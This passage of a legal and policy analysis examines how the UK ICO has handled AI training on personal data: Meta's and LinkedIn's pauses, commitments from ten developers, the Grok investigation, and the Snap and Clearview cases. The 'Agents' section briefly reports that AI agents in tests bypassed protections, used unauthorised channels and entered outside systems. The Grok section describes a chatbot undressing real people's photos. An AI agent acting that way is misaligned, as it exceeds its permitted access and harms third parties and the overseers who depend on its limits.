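The argument about sensitive data was probably the hardest for Meta to answer. In a separate case before the EU's Court of Justice, the company had said that it "does not separate" special category data from other data. Meta therefore seemed likely to train on posts about health or religion along with everything else, on a legal ground that is not sufficient for such posts. The condition for data that people have made public themselves might have covered some of these posts, but not Tom's. Neither Meta nor the ICO mentioned sensitive data in their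 September statements.

The group argued that the matter was urgent because training is difficult to undo. Meta said a successful objection would apply "going forward", so anyone who objected too late might never get their data out of the model.

The ICO answered on 25 September, 12 days after Meta announced it would resume. O'Callaghan (2024), the ICO's head of public affairs, wrote in *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI* that the regulator had noted the complaint "to inform our work" and had discussed the group's areas of concern with Meta. O'Callaghan repeated that the ICO had not approved the processing, but said it was confident in its approach because Meta had already made changes at its request. The ICO offered the group a meeting. O'Callaghan did not say whether any of the legal arguments was correct, or why the ICO had decided against an order.

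The complainants could do little about that. Delli Santi notes that a company can appeal against an ICO order, whereas the courts and the tribunal have given the ICO very wide discretion over how it handles complaints from the public. The five users could still have asked a court for a compliance order against Meta, at their own expense and risk.

### What the pause cost

Meta said in June that the delay was "a step backwards for European innovation" and for competition in AI, and would hold up the benefits of AI for people in Europe. Readers can check some of these claims against Meta's own releases over the following months.

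The pause did not delay Meta's best model. On 23 July, in the sixth week of the pause, the company released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks that version second among the 67 models the research group was tracking at the time. Meta let developers download the model (Meta, *Introducing Llama 3.1*, 2024).

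UK posts could hardly have been part of it in any case. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the pretraining data contained knowledge only up to the end of 2023. The amount of computation is also revealing. Pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs usually achieve around 40% of the maximum. On those figures:

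3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks

Meta had planned to start using UK posts on 26 June. It released the model less than four weeks after that date and needed part of that time for fine-tuning and testing, so it must have done most of the pretraining, and probably all of it, before 26 June.

Meta kept developing versions of Llama that handle images, video and speech, which were still unfinished in July. The pause could have affected these later models more, because public photos on Facebook and Instagram would have been useful for them. Meta had unveiled five other multimodal models in June, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The company also kept using posts from other countries. ITPro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data* reported in June that training would continue outside the UK and the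 EU, and its *Meta will go ahead with plans to use UK data* noted in September that Meta had been using data from the US and other countries for some time.

The missing text was probably a small part of what a model like Llama 3.1 needs. If 50 million UK users had each written 2,000 words of public posts and comments, the total would be 100 billion words, or roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the UK posts would have added less than 1%. Even if users had written five times as much, Meta could have replaced the quantity from other sources. British slang and references to British television would have been harder to replace, and Meta seems to have wanted the posts for this material. In its account of its training data, Meta says public and licensed data provide the breadth for "general intelligence", while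 content from its own products makes the models more aware of context.

British users got the Meta AI assistant later than users in many other countries. By 23 July it was available in 22 countries, not including the UK. It launched in the UK on 9 October, the same day as in Brazil, the Philippines and three other countries (Meta, 2024). Owners of Meta's smart glasses in the UK also got the assistant, at first with voice support only. The Herald reported that the tools would initially work inside Facebook and Instagram.

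If Meta would otherwise have launched the assistant in the UK on 26 June, the first day of the planned training, the pause delayed it by 15 weeks. That estimate is probably too high, because Meta had never promised a summer launch. In May its target was the end of the year, and it launched almost 12 weeks before then. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in September that resuming would bring the tools to the UK "much sooner". That may be true compared with an open-ended pause, such as the one in the EU.

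The October launch also weakens Meta's reason for holding the assistant back. In June Meta had said it could not launch in Europe because, without local information, it could offer people only "a second-rate experience". Yet it launched in the UK 26 days after announcing that it would resume training, and about three weeks after the first new notices. Meta could have fine-tuned a model on some UK posts in that time, but it is unlikely to have pretrained a new one on them, so the first British users probably used a model that had learned little or nothing from British Facebook posts. Meta seems more likely to have been waiting for an understanding with the regulator than for the data.

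British companies lost even less, because they could download Llama 3.1 during the pause and build on it. In mid-July Meta told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models from the EU because of uncertainty about data protection, but would launch them in the UK, where it saw less uncertainty. The UK's law was almost identical and Meta's training was also on hold there, so the company was evidently reacting to how the regulators behaved. The UK regulator was cooperative and the pause was short.

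Meta's argument about competition is stronger. If Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, as Meta said, a pause that applied only to Meta put it at a disadvantage. The ICO was talking to all three companies, but only Meta had announced its plans to users in advance, and stopping it may lead other companies to give less notice. Delli Santi of the Open Rights Group makes the opposite argument, that letting big platforms train on their users' posts without consent favours them over new companies that have no such archive. Neither effect can have been large over the three months, because the UK data would have added so little.

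### Success or surrender

In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), the ICO counts the episode as a success, listing Meta with Microsoft and LinkedIn as companies whose AI products changed after it intervened. The ICO says an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and will benefit from changes that improve transparency and "stop data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations".

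This claim is only partly convincing in Meta's case. The ICO quickly obtained a delay and a better form. But the 18 million are people who use AI, while Meta's plan affected the people whose posts it wanted, whether or not they used AI. The Open Rights Group put their number at more than 50 million, a rough estimate because nobody outside Meta knows how many people use both Facebook and Instagram. The phrase about legal obligations also suggests that Meta had met them by the time it resumed, which the ICO had been careful not to say in September 2024.

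Campaigners thought the ICO had given in. The Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* called a simpler opt-out "an inadequate response" and asked the ICO to justify its refusal to issue a binding order. It pointed out that Meta had not said how people could have their data deleted after training, and that EU users were still protected by the pause. The group thought Meta should have asked people to opt in, and presumably many fewer people would have opted in than failed to opt out.

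UK law does not require consent if a company can rely on legitimate interests, so the campaigners are right about consent only if Meta fails the three-part test. The ICO could have ruled on that but chose not to. Delli Santi suggests this was because enforcement action could have led to appeals from companies with vast legal resources, while approval would have committed the ICO to a reading of the law that might later prove wrong. This is speculation about motives, but it fits what the ICO did. Meta was able to train on the posts without a ruling that this was lawful, and anyone who wants a ruling will have to go to court.

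## LinkedIn's pause and the supervision of eleven AI developers

The ICO obtained a second voluntary pause a week after Meta announced that it would resume training in the UK. On 20 September 2024 the ICO said that LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, had suspended AI training on UK members' data after the regulator raised concerns. This pause lasted more than four times as long as Meta's. In 2025 the ICO began supervising eleven AI developers together, and in October 2026 it announced what ten of them had changed or promised to change.

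### LinkedIn stops and starts again

LinkedIn had added a setting to members' accounts that allowed it to train generative AI on their data unless they switched it off. Members found the setting before LinkedIn updated its privacy policy to explain it. LinkedIn had left out members in the EU and Switzerland from the start, but not those in the UK.

The ICO deserves more credit here than in Meta's case. Meta was already stopping in the EU at the Irish regulator's request, whereas LinkedIn stopped only in the UK, as delli Santi pointed out at the time. LinkedIn also seems to have begun training, because the ICO spoke of it suspending that training, while Meta had only postponed a plan. However, LinkedIn was getting bad publicity that week and already had the means to exclude a whole region, so the request was easy to grant.

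According to the law firm RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, the ICO wanted companies in LinkedIn's position to explain in plain language how they use members' data and to make objecting simpler, with clear opt-outs. RPC expected LinkedIn to talk further with the ICO and then return, possibly with an altered plan.

LinkedIn resumed on 3 November 2025, about six weeks after telling members that it would.

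| | Meta | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | Training on UK posts had not begun | Training on UK data had apparently begun |
| Length of the pause | 13 weeks | 58 weeks |
| The EU during the pause | Also on hold | LinkedIn had not started there |
| Data used afterwards | Adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions | Profile details and public posts, but not private messages |
| Legal ground | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
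| How to refuse | An objection form | A switch in the account settings, on by default |

LinkedIn's switch is better than Meta's form because members can opt out in one step without giving reasons. But it doesn't protect Hannah if a colleague posts about her sick leave. Opting out also doesn't affect training LinkedIn has already done, so members who missed the notice in those six weeks permanently lost the chance to keep their data out of that training.

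LinkedIn probably paused for longer than Meta because it was waiting until it could launch across Europe, where the Irish regulator takes the lead. It started training on EU and Swiss members' data on the same day that it resumed in the UK, whereas Meta had gone ahead in the UK without waiting for Ireland. The longer pause therefore does not mean that the ICO won more concessions from LinkedIn. Both companies trained on public posts without consent, and both gave people a somewhat easier way to refuse.

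### From single requests to a programme

Both pauses began when users noticed that a company had changed its terms. Relying on users to notice is a poor way to supervise an industry, since a company that scrapes the web has no users to notify and may attract no complaints. In December 2024, the ICO's *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) reported a "serious lack of transparency" about training data and said developers had no excuse for failing to build data protection into their systems.

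In June 2025 the ICO published a strategy on AI and biometrics. One of its three priorities was the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. Arnold & Porter listed the others as automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and police use of facial recognition. They expected the ICO to look into all three on its own initiative.

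The supervision programme followed the same year. Stan reports that the ICO chose eleven companies by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. None of these criteria concerns how capable a company's models are, so a laboratory with a very powerful model but few British customers might not have been chosen. The list includes the leading American laboratories because they have many UK users and very large data sets. It also includes Stability AI, best known for image generators, and Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses.

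### What the ten companies agreed to

On 8 October 2026 the ICO named ten companies that had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It published a report the same day, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the changes are clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Poireault's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026) lists the four things the ICO now asks of every developer that trains on personal data.

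To show a lawful basis, developers usually write an assessment of their legitimate interests. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Apple has promised to add detail to its assessment about its purposes for processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters. This should make it easier for the ICO to check the three-part legitimate interests test, but the promise doesn't commit Apple to improving its filters.

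**Meaningful transparency.** Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes for using personal data at each stage of developing a model. Such a policy suits Hannah, who may never have used a chatbot, but she would have to know that the policy exists. The ICO also wants developers to demonstrate that their transparency measures work, according to Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025).

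Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* recounts that the ICO had found developers often ignored people's requests to exercise their data rights and built systems that could not answer them. Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* reports that developers replied that these rights are hard to honour once the data is in a model, while civil society groups wanted them to retrain on lawful data. Under a realistic commitment between these positions, a developer could offer Hannah a form that needs no account, search its stored data for her name, and stop its chatbot from answering questions about her health, although the model might still have learned from Tom's post.

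Safeguards have to reduce risk materially, so a developer must show that they work as well as that they exist. One test is to try to make the model repeat its training data. The ICO pointed to a growing number of reports that people can do this, and Poireault notes that the extracted text may include email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that give one program access to another.

Of the four demands, only the one for safeguards is likely to change the data a company trains a model on. The other three concern what the company writes down, what it tells people and how it answers them, so a developer could meet all three and still train on almost exactly the same data.

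Some of the changes are also still promises. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep them.

### The ICO's admission about training

The ICO also acknowledged in its report, quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, that current methods of training foundation models create "technical challenges" for legal compliance. It said it was "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government" because a solution would need industry, regulators and ministers to work together.

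The ICO did not say that any of the ten companies is breaking the law, a finding it would have to make before it could issue an enforcement notice. But it would have little reason to take the problem to ministers if it thought the companies' promises would make their training fully lawful. In 2024, Almond had blamed developers who did not build in data protection. By October 2026, the ICO was suggesting that part of the difficulty lies in the law, or at least in how the law fits this technology.

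The rule on special category data is probably the largest part of that difficulty. The ICO singled it out in its 2025 strategy. Lawyers were then still debating which Article 9 condition could cover sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, according to Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*. A company that scrapes the web can't arrange to meet a condition in advance, as a company training a medical model on patient records can, because it doesn't know what sensitive data it will collect. Jameson concludes that no Article 9 condition fits model development neatly or generally, and calls this a known problem without a solution.

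Filtering does not solve this problem. A developer has to collect Tom's post before it can find out that the post mentions Hannah's illness, and collecting is already processing. A filter that removed every page about chemotherapy would also remove medical textbooks and hospital advice, so it must pick out the sentences that connect an illness to a real person, and it will miss some. If a scrape contained 100 million such sentences and the filter caught 99% of them, a million would remain, and Article 9 has no exception for small proportions.

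The EU's regulators have drafted a way round this. The European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, accepts in draft guidelines on web scraping that a developer often cannot tell until afterwards whether it has collected sensitive data. The Board relies on *GC and Others*, a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. In its view, stray sensitive data may fall outside the strict prohibition, case by case, if four conditions hold:

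- the processing resembles what a search engine does
- the developer did not intend to collect the data
- it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand that the scrape would capture it
- the developer takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

A company that scraped Tom's post could probably show that it was not looking for Hannah's diagnosis and could not have known where to expect it. An output filter might satisfy the last condition. The argument's weak point is the comparison with a search engine, which the ICO had already doubted in 2024. British developers can still try the argument, because the Court decided *GC and Others* in 2019, before the UK left the EU's legal system, and British courts generally still follow rulings from that period. Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover only sensitive data collected incidentally, and a developer that scraped a forum for cancer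 patients could hardly claim that.

Ministers could act without a new Act of Parliament, because section 10 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them add conditions for processing special category data, with Parliament's approval. They could add one for sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally while training a model, and require filtering in return. They would probably have to argue that such training serves a substantial public interest, and civil society groups would surely contest that. In its public statement, the ICO mentions only raising the problem, so it is unclear whether it has asked for anything this specific.

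Until the law changes, a claimant could cite the ICO's admission as evidence that developers are not complying. A developer facing an order could cite the same admission to argue that the ICO was punishing one company for a difficulty it had described as common to the whole industry.

### Why commitments and not orders

The ICO calls its approach "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". It says it will keep working with developers that engage constructively, and will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. This approach resembles the written assurances in its draft enforcement guidance.

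Politics probably played a part as well. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation, and the ICO (2026) replied on 29 May with its priorities for the year, including its code of practice on AI. In a letter of 30 January about economic growth, the ICO (2026) listed "removing unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs" among its aims and estimated that it had generated about £233 million of value for British businesses over five years. The ICO decides its own cases, but a regulator that reports to ministers on the burdens it has removed would find it awkward to ban the training of products those ministers want to encourage. An ICO official has said that "light-touch" interventions on training help companies get their products to market (MLex, *AI products getting to market in UK*).

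The ICO was also poorly placed to fight a large legal case. It lost its Commissioner and, as Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* recounts, its sponsoring department, the latter less than a week after the government named the ICO's new board. Temporary leaders would hesitate to start litigation that their successors would have to finish.

There is still a good case for commitments. The ICO got something from ten companies in about two years. Orders could have led to ten appeals, perhaps as slow as Experian's, and people like Hannah would normally have had no better notice or form until those appeals ended. An order against one company would also have put it at a disadvantage to the other nine, which train in much the same way.

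The best argument for the ICO is that an order must remedy the failure. A developer can easily add a missing privacy notice. But if the failure is having scraped a million stray sentences about people's health, the only known complete remedy is not to scrape, and ordering that would come close to banning pretraining as developers now do it. A tribunal would want to know why the harm justified such an order and why every other developer could carry on.

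Critics can answer that the ICO has made the law optional. It has said that the industry's methods are hard to reconcile with the statute, but it has accepted better paperwork and is now taking the industry's problem to ministers, who may well change the statute. A company that breaks a commitment commits no new offence and faces no automatic fine, so the ICO would have to prove the original breach. No court has had the chance to rule on whether the training is lawful. A developer can conclude that it is better off training first and negotiating later.

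People outside the negotiations have few ways to influence them. In June 2026 campaigners accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data-protection complaints and threatened to sue, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The ICO's new system for sorting complaints was described as a "digital bin". The dispute is not specifically about AI, but it weakens the argument that anyone unhappy with the October commitments can simply complain.

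The defence is a convincing argument against a ban but a much weaker one against a narrow order. The ICO could have ordered one developer to publish a proper notice about scraped data and to open its objection form to people without accounts. Such an order would have been easy to obey and hard to attack as disproportionate, and would have given a tribunal something to rule on. The ICO also had evidence, having found in 2024 that many developers were failing in these basic duties. Osborne Clarke thought that enforcement could follow if they did not improve. Perhaps they improved enough, but the other ten developers might have promised more, or sooner, if one had received an order.

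### xAI and the Grok investigation

The eleventh company was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. It made no commitments in October because the ICO had paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok, the company's chatbot.

The investigation began on 3 February 2026, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update*. It covers X.AI LLC, which develops Grok, and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company behind the social network X in Europe. Users had been asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it had often done so. The ICO is examining how the two companies processed personal data in connection with Grok, and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. In a statement PYMNTS quoted from Reuters, the ICO spoke of "a risk of significant potential harm to the public" and said it would assess whether safeguards and controls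 were sufficient to prevent abuse.

Data-protection law applies quite well to fake images that undress real people. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and so is a fake image that people will take to be her. Altering the photograph is processing. Whoever is the controller must treat her fairly, design the system with her rights in mind, and have a legal ground for the processing. Legitimate interest is one such ground, but it is hard to see how a company could claim it for undressing her.

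The ICO can also investigate xAI. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* explains that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, can investigate X as the platform on which the images spread, but cannot directly investigate xAI. The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if it is not a search service, does not let users share content with each other and cannot generate pornographic content. Macfarlanes points out that the maker of the images may therefore avoid responsibility while the distributor is blamed. The UK GDPR applies to any controller within its territorial reach, so it does not have this gap.

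If the ICO found a breach, its order would most naturally cover what Grok does with people's photographs. It could ban xAI from generating sexualised images of identifiable people, or from editing uploaded photographs of them until it had working safeguards. Neither ban would stop xAI from training its next model. The ICO might go further if it traced the fault to the training data, for instance if xAI had trained the image generator on intimate pictures of real people. But training did not prompt this case, unlike the one Ireland's regulator took to court in 2024 over the use of X posts to train Grok.

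The investigation was still under way on 8 October 2026, eight months after it began. Pausing the supervision in the meantime is understandable, because a company under formal investigation will be wary of what it volunteers. But the odd result is that the company that gave the ICO the most cause for alarm is the only one of the eleven that has not told it how it will improve its handling of training data.

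### Agents

The ICO has begun to take the same informal approach to AI agents, which use tools and websites to carry out tasks with little human oversight. In October it said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and entered outside systems, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

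AI agents can process personal data even if no model trains on it. If Hannah emails Tom about her treatment and Tom's agent reads his inbox, the agent processes her health data, and she has no setting to prevent this. An agent that breaks into another company's system may reach the records of thousands of people who have never heard of its developer. The ICO could then look for a specific breach with a date and identifiable victims, which would support an order more easily than a general complaint about scraping.

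The ICO invited evidence on agents until 20 November 2026 and will use it in future guidance and its code of practice on AI. It has also named as a priority the growing personalisation of chatbots, including those people use for role-play and companionship.

Its choice of the AI Security Institute is notable because the institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Data-protection law has no general exemption for safety testing. If an evaluator's agent left the test environment and accessed a real customer database, the evaluator might also have to answer to the ICO.

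## Snap and Clearview AI: two formal cases and how they ended

The ICO has proposed or issued orders against two companies over their own AI products. In May 2022 it ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting pictures of UK residents and to delete the ones it had. Clearview is still fighting the order in court. In October 2023 the ICO threatened to stop Snap, the American company that owns Snapchat, from running a chatbot in the UK. It closed the case seven months later, after Snap rewrote a document.

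Neither case concerned training a frontier model. Snap built its chatbot on a model OpenAI had already trained, and Clearview was building a searchable database of faces.

### Snap's chatbot and its risk assessment

Snap started thinking about a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all its UK users on 19 April. When a user types a question, Snap sends it to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier questions, an indication of whether the user is aged 13 to 17, and the user's city if they have shared their location. If the question suggests the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which generates an advertisement.

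Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, before a controller starts any processing that is likely to be high-risk, it must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the ICO before going ahead.

In March, after the first launch, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting, and they met on 20 April, the day after the second launch. When the ICO asked for the risk assessment, Snap replied that it was still updating it and "was not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO then issued an information notice, and by 5 June it had received four complete versions of the assessment. The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June and gave Snap a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October.

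The ICO set out its objections in *Decision of the Information Commissioner following provisional findings of infringements* (2024). Snap had not properly explained how it used people's questions for advertising, or how generative AI changed the data it handled. It wrote that the risks were greater for teenagers, but in the first two versions it listed no extra measures to protect them. It relied on an in-app warning against sharing sensitive information, then removed that warning. In all four versions, Snap recorded that a high risk to teenagers remained and that it had "accepted" it, yet it had not consulted the ICO.

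### What the ICO threatened

The proposed order would have banned Snap from processing UK users' data for any purpose connected with My AI. This would have prevented Snap from offering the chatbot in the UK, as the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) explained. The rest of Snapchat could have continued to operate.

The ban would have lasted until Snap produced a new assessment and the ICO confirmed in writing that it was good enough. The second condition would have given the ICO a lot of control over the timing. Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023, less than seven weeks after the preliminary notice. The ICO then held a hearing, asked more questions, and announced its decision on 21 May 2024. It found that the assessment had complied with the law since November. The ban never took effect, so Snap did not have to switch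 anything off. If it had, My AI could have been unavailable for six months after Snap had done what the ICO wanted, although the ICO might have worked faster with the service offline.

### Why the ICO closed the case

In the fifth assessment, Snap described the processing in much more detail and dealt with teenagers separately. The ICO decided that this assessment met Article 35, so it had no grounds for the order it had proposed.

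The ICO also dropped the allegation about consultation. A senior Snap executive said in a witness statement that the company had judged the remaining risk to teenagers to be medium, but that someone had recorded it wrongly in the first version. The ICO accepted this, though it noted that Snap had repeated the mistake three times despite describing its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous".

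The alleged breach concerned paperwork, so Snap could remedy it by improving the paperwork. Snap also revised the notice that people see when they first use My AI and gave parents a switch to turn the chatbot off on a teenager's account. But the ICO did not require Snap to use a different model, collect less data or exclude teenagers. It also said it had made no findings about Snap's wider processing, so the decision does not establish that My AI was lawful in other respects.

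The ICO made no final finding about whether the first four versions of Snap's assessment broke the law. The law requires the assessment before the processing, but Snap completed an adequate one almost nine months after the first launch. An order could not have remedied that retroactively, though the ICO could still have issued a reprimand or a fine.

*Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, took the outcome as a sign that the ICO was keeping its promise to be a pro-innovation regulator, "for now". The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing products to market. A company could reasonably draw the opposite lesson from the case, since Snap launched first, improved its assessment under threat of an order, and paid no penalty.

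Brackwell could probably avoid a threatened halt to its training in the same way if a poor assessment were its only failure. Rewriting the assessment would not resolve a finding that Brackwell had no legal ground for using the data, which is the kind of finding the ICO made against Clearview.

### Clearview's database of faces

Clearview scrapes photographs from the public internet. It discards those without a face and turns each face in the rest into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar faces have similar numbers. A client, usually a police force, uploads a picture of someone and receives up to 120 pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025).

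If a friend posted a photograph of Hannah at a hospital fundraiser, Clearview could copy the photograph and its caption. A police force in Panama, where Clearview had clients, could then upload a different picture of her and find out about the fundraiser.

Some UK organisations tried Clearview's service between June 2019 and March 2020 and made 721 searches. Its former UK clients included the Metropolitan Police and the Ministry of Defence, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The ICO investigated jointly with its Australian counterpart. In November 2021 it warned Clearview of a possible fine of more than £17 million, Computer Weekly reported, but when it issued its notices on 18 May 2022, it fined the company £7,552,800.

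The ICO found that Clearview had breached most of the rules that matter for AI training, including those on legal grounds, special category data, notice, objection and erasure. It ordered the company to stop obtaining and using UK residents' personal data from the public internet, and to delete what it had (Local Government Lawyer's *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*). Of the ICO's orders against AI companies, this one comes closest to a ban on scraping. A model developer would find it very hard to comply with the same order, because almost any large scrape of the web contains data about people in the UK.

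### Four years of argument about jurisdiction

Clearview appealed in June 2022. It disputed the breaches and also argued that the UK GDPR did not apply to it. The courts have focused on the second argument since then.

The First-tier Tribunal decided in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. It agreed with the ICO that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour, some of it in the UK, and that Clearview's processing was closely connected with that monitoring. But all of these clients did police or national security work for countries outside the UK and the EU. EU data-protection law excluded activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK kept that exclusion after Brexit. The tribunal thought that the exclusion covered both the clients' work and Clearview's processing.

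The Upper Tribunal overturned this ruling on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only matters that EU countries had kept under their own control, such as their own national security, and does not extend to foreign governments or companies that sell to them. A private company can share a foreign state's immunity if it acts as that state's servant or agent in exercising sovereign authority, but Clearview did not claim to be either. Its barrister argued that the company's processing was inseparable from its clients'. The judges replied that the two were no more merged than in any other transaction where one party sends data to another.

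Clearview does not have to pay the fine yet, so Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* was only partly right. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

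Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out Clearview's three grounds, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview says that:

- it does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour
- its processing is not "related to" any monitoring by its clients
- even if it is, services to foreign states fall outside the UK GDPR.

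Privacy International says Clearview must win the first point and one of the other two for the appeal to succeed. If the judges decide that the company itself monitors people, the appeal fails.

There was no sign of a judgment by early December 2026. If Clearview wins, the order and the fine will no longer stand. If it loses, the First-tier Tribunal still has to hold the hearing about the breaches, which would begin more than four and a half years after the ICO made the order. The losing side could ask to go to the Supreme Court before that hearing. About a year earlier, barristers writing in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* already saw the delay as a vivid illustration of how hard it is to regulate global technology companies.

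### Whether Clearview has deleted anything

There is no public evidence that Clearview has deleted any pictures because of the order. It has probably never had to, since an appeal suspends an ordinary enforcement notice. Clearview argues in court that having to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This also suggests that it still has the pictures. It may have deleted some earlier, because it used to let UK residents ask it to stop using theirs.

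*The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, notes that Clearview's database was said to hold more than 60 billion images by March 2026. That is about three times the figure at the first hearing.

Obeying the order would also be difficult, because a photograph does not show where the person in it lives. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images came with location data. It faced a similar problem in Illinois, where it settled a lawsuit in May 2022. It blocked searches of photographs tagged as taken there, and stopped creating vectors from images whose metadata, server or web address linked them to the state.

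Clearview could do the same for the UK, which would catch many pictures on British websites but miss an untagged photograph of Hannah on an American one. To be sure of finding her, the company would have to work out who she was and where she lived, which is even more intrusive than keeping the photograph. A developer told to remove UK residents' data from a training set would face the same problem with Tom's post.

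### Which companies have to obey the UK GDPR

A company must comply with the UK GDPR if it meets any one of the three main tests in Article 3.

| Test | Whose data it covers | Snap | Clearview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a UK establishment, and processes data in the context of that establishment's activities | Anyone's, in any country | Met | Not met |
| The company offers goods or services to people in the UK, and the processing is related to this | People in the UK | Met | The ICO did not rely on it |
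| The company monitors behaviour that takes place in the UK, or does processing related to such monitoring | People in the UK | Not needed | Before the Court of Appeal |

An establishment can be a branch office or a subsidiary, and the test applies wherever the computers are. The difference in the second column matters for AI training because the ICO could act on a whole training set under the establishment test, but only on the part about people in the UK under the other two.

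The Snap case shows how the establishment test works for an American company. In the preliminary notice, the ICO treated both Snap Inc. in California and its British subsidiary, Snap Group Limited, as controllers. Snap replied that the parent made all the decisions about My AI and that the subsidiary only resold Snapchat. The ICO accepted this, partly because every executive and team Snap listed as involved in the decision to launch My AI belonged to the parent.

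UK data protection law still applied to Snap. The ICO found that the Californian parent was established in the UK through either its London office or its subsidiary. The parent processed data in the context of that establishment's activities because local staff supported My AI with legal, policy and communications work. Snap also met the second test because it offered the chatbot to people in the UK. The company had accepted both points in its own assessment, so nobody tested the ICO's reasoning on appeal.

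### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of its research there, so it has a UK establishment. If its London company helps decide what goes into a training set and why, that company is a controller, and the UK GDPR applies even if the training takes place in an American data centre.

It is less clear which Google company is the controller. Google might argue, as Snap did, that the American parent makes all the important decisions. The ICO would then want to know who took part in those decisions, and people in London presumably did. Even if the parent were the only controller, Google would find it difficult to claim that training designed by London researchers had nothing to do with the London office's activities.

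So the ICO fairly clearly has jurisdiction over DeepMind, though it would have to be careful about which company it named in an order. It could start by naming both, as it did with Snap.

### A US laboratory with a London office

For an American laboratory, the answer depends on what its London staff do. If they help to build training sets or run training, the laboratory is in much the same position as DeepMind. If they only sell subscriptions and talk to ministers, it has a better argument, because a team in California may finish training a model months before anyone in London has anything to do with it.

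The ICO could still rely on *Google Spain* (2014). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google's American parent ran its search engine in the context of the activities of its Spanish subsidiary, which only sold advertising, because the advertising paid for the search engine. The ICO could argue that a London sales office likewise helps to pay for training, so the training is carried out in the context of that office's activities. But people in Spain were already using the search engine, and no UK court has decided whether the same reasoning applies to a model that is still in training and has no UK users.

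The second test is easy to apply to the laboratory's own users. If the laboratory offers a chatbot in the UK and trains on what British users type, the training is closely related to the service. The test is harder to apply to Hannah, because the laboratory scraped Tom's post about her and has never offered her anything.

In *Soriano*, a 2021 case about articles on an American news website, the Court of Appeal assumed that the person whose data a company processes need not be the person it offers a service to. If that is right, Hannah is covered as long as scraping and training are "related to" offering the chatbot. They probably are, in the ordinary meaning of the words, because the chatbot would not exist without them. But nobody in *Soriano* argued against the assumption, so a laboratory could still challenge it.

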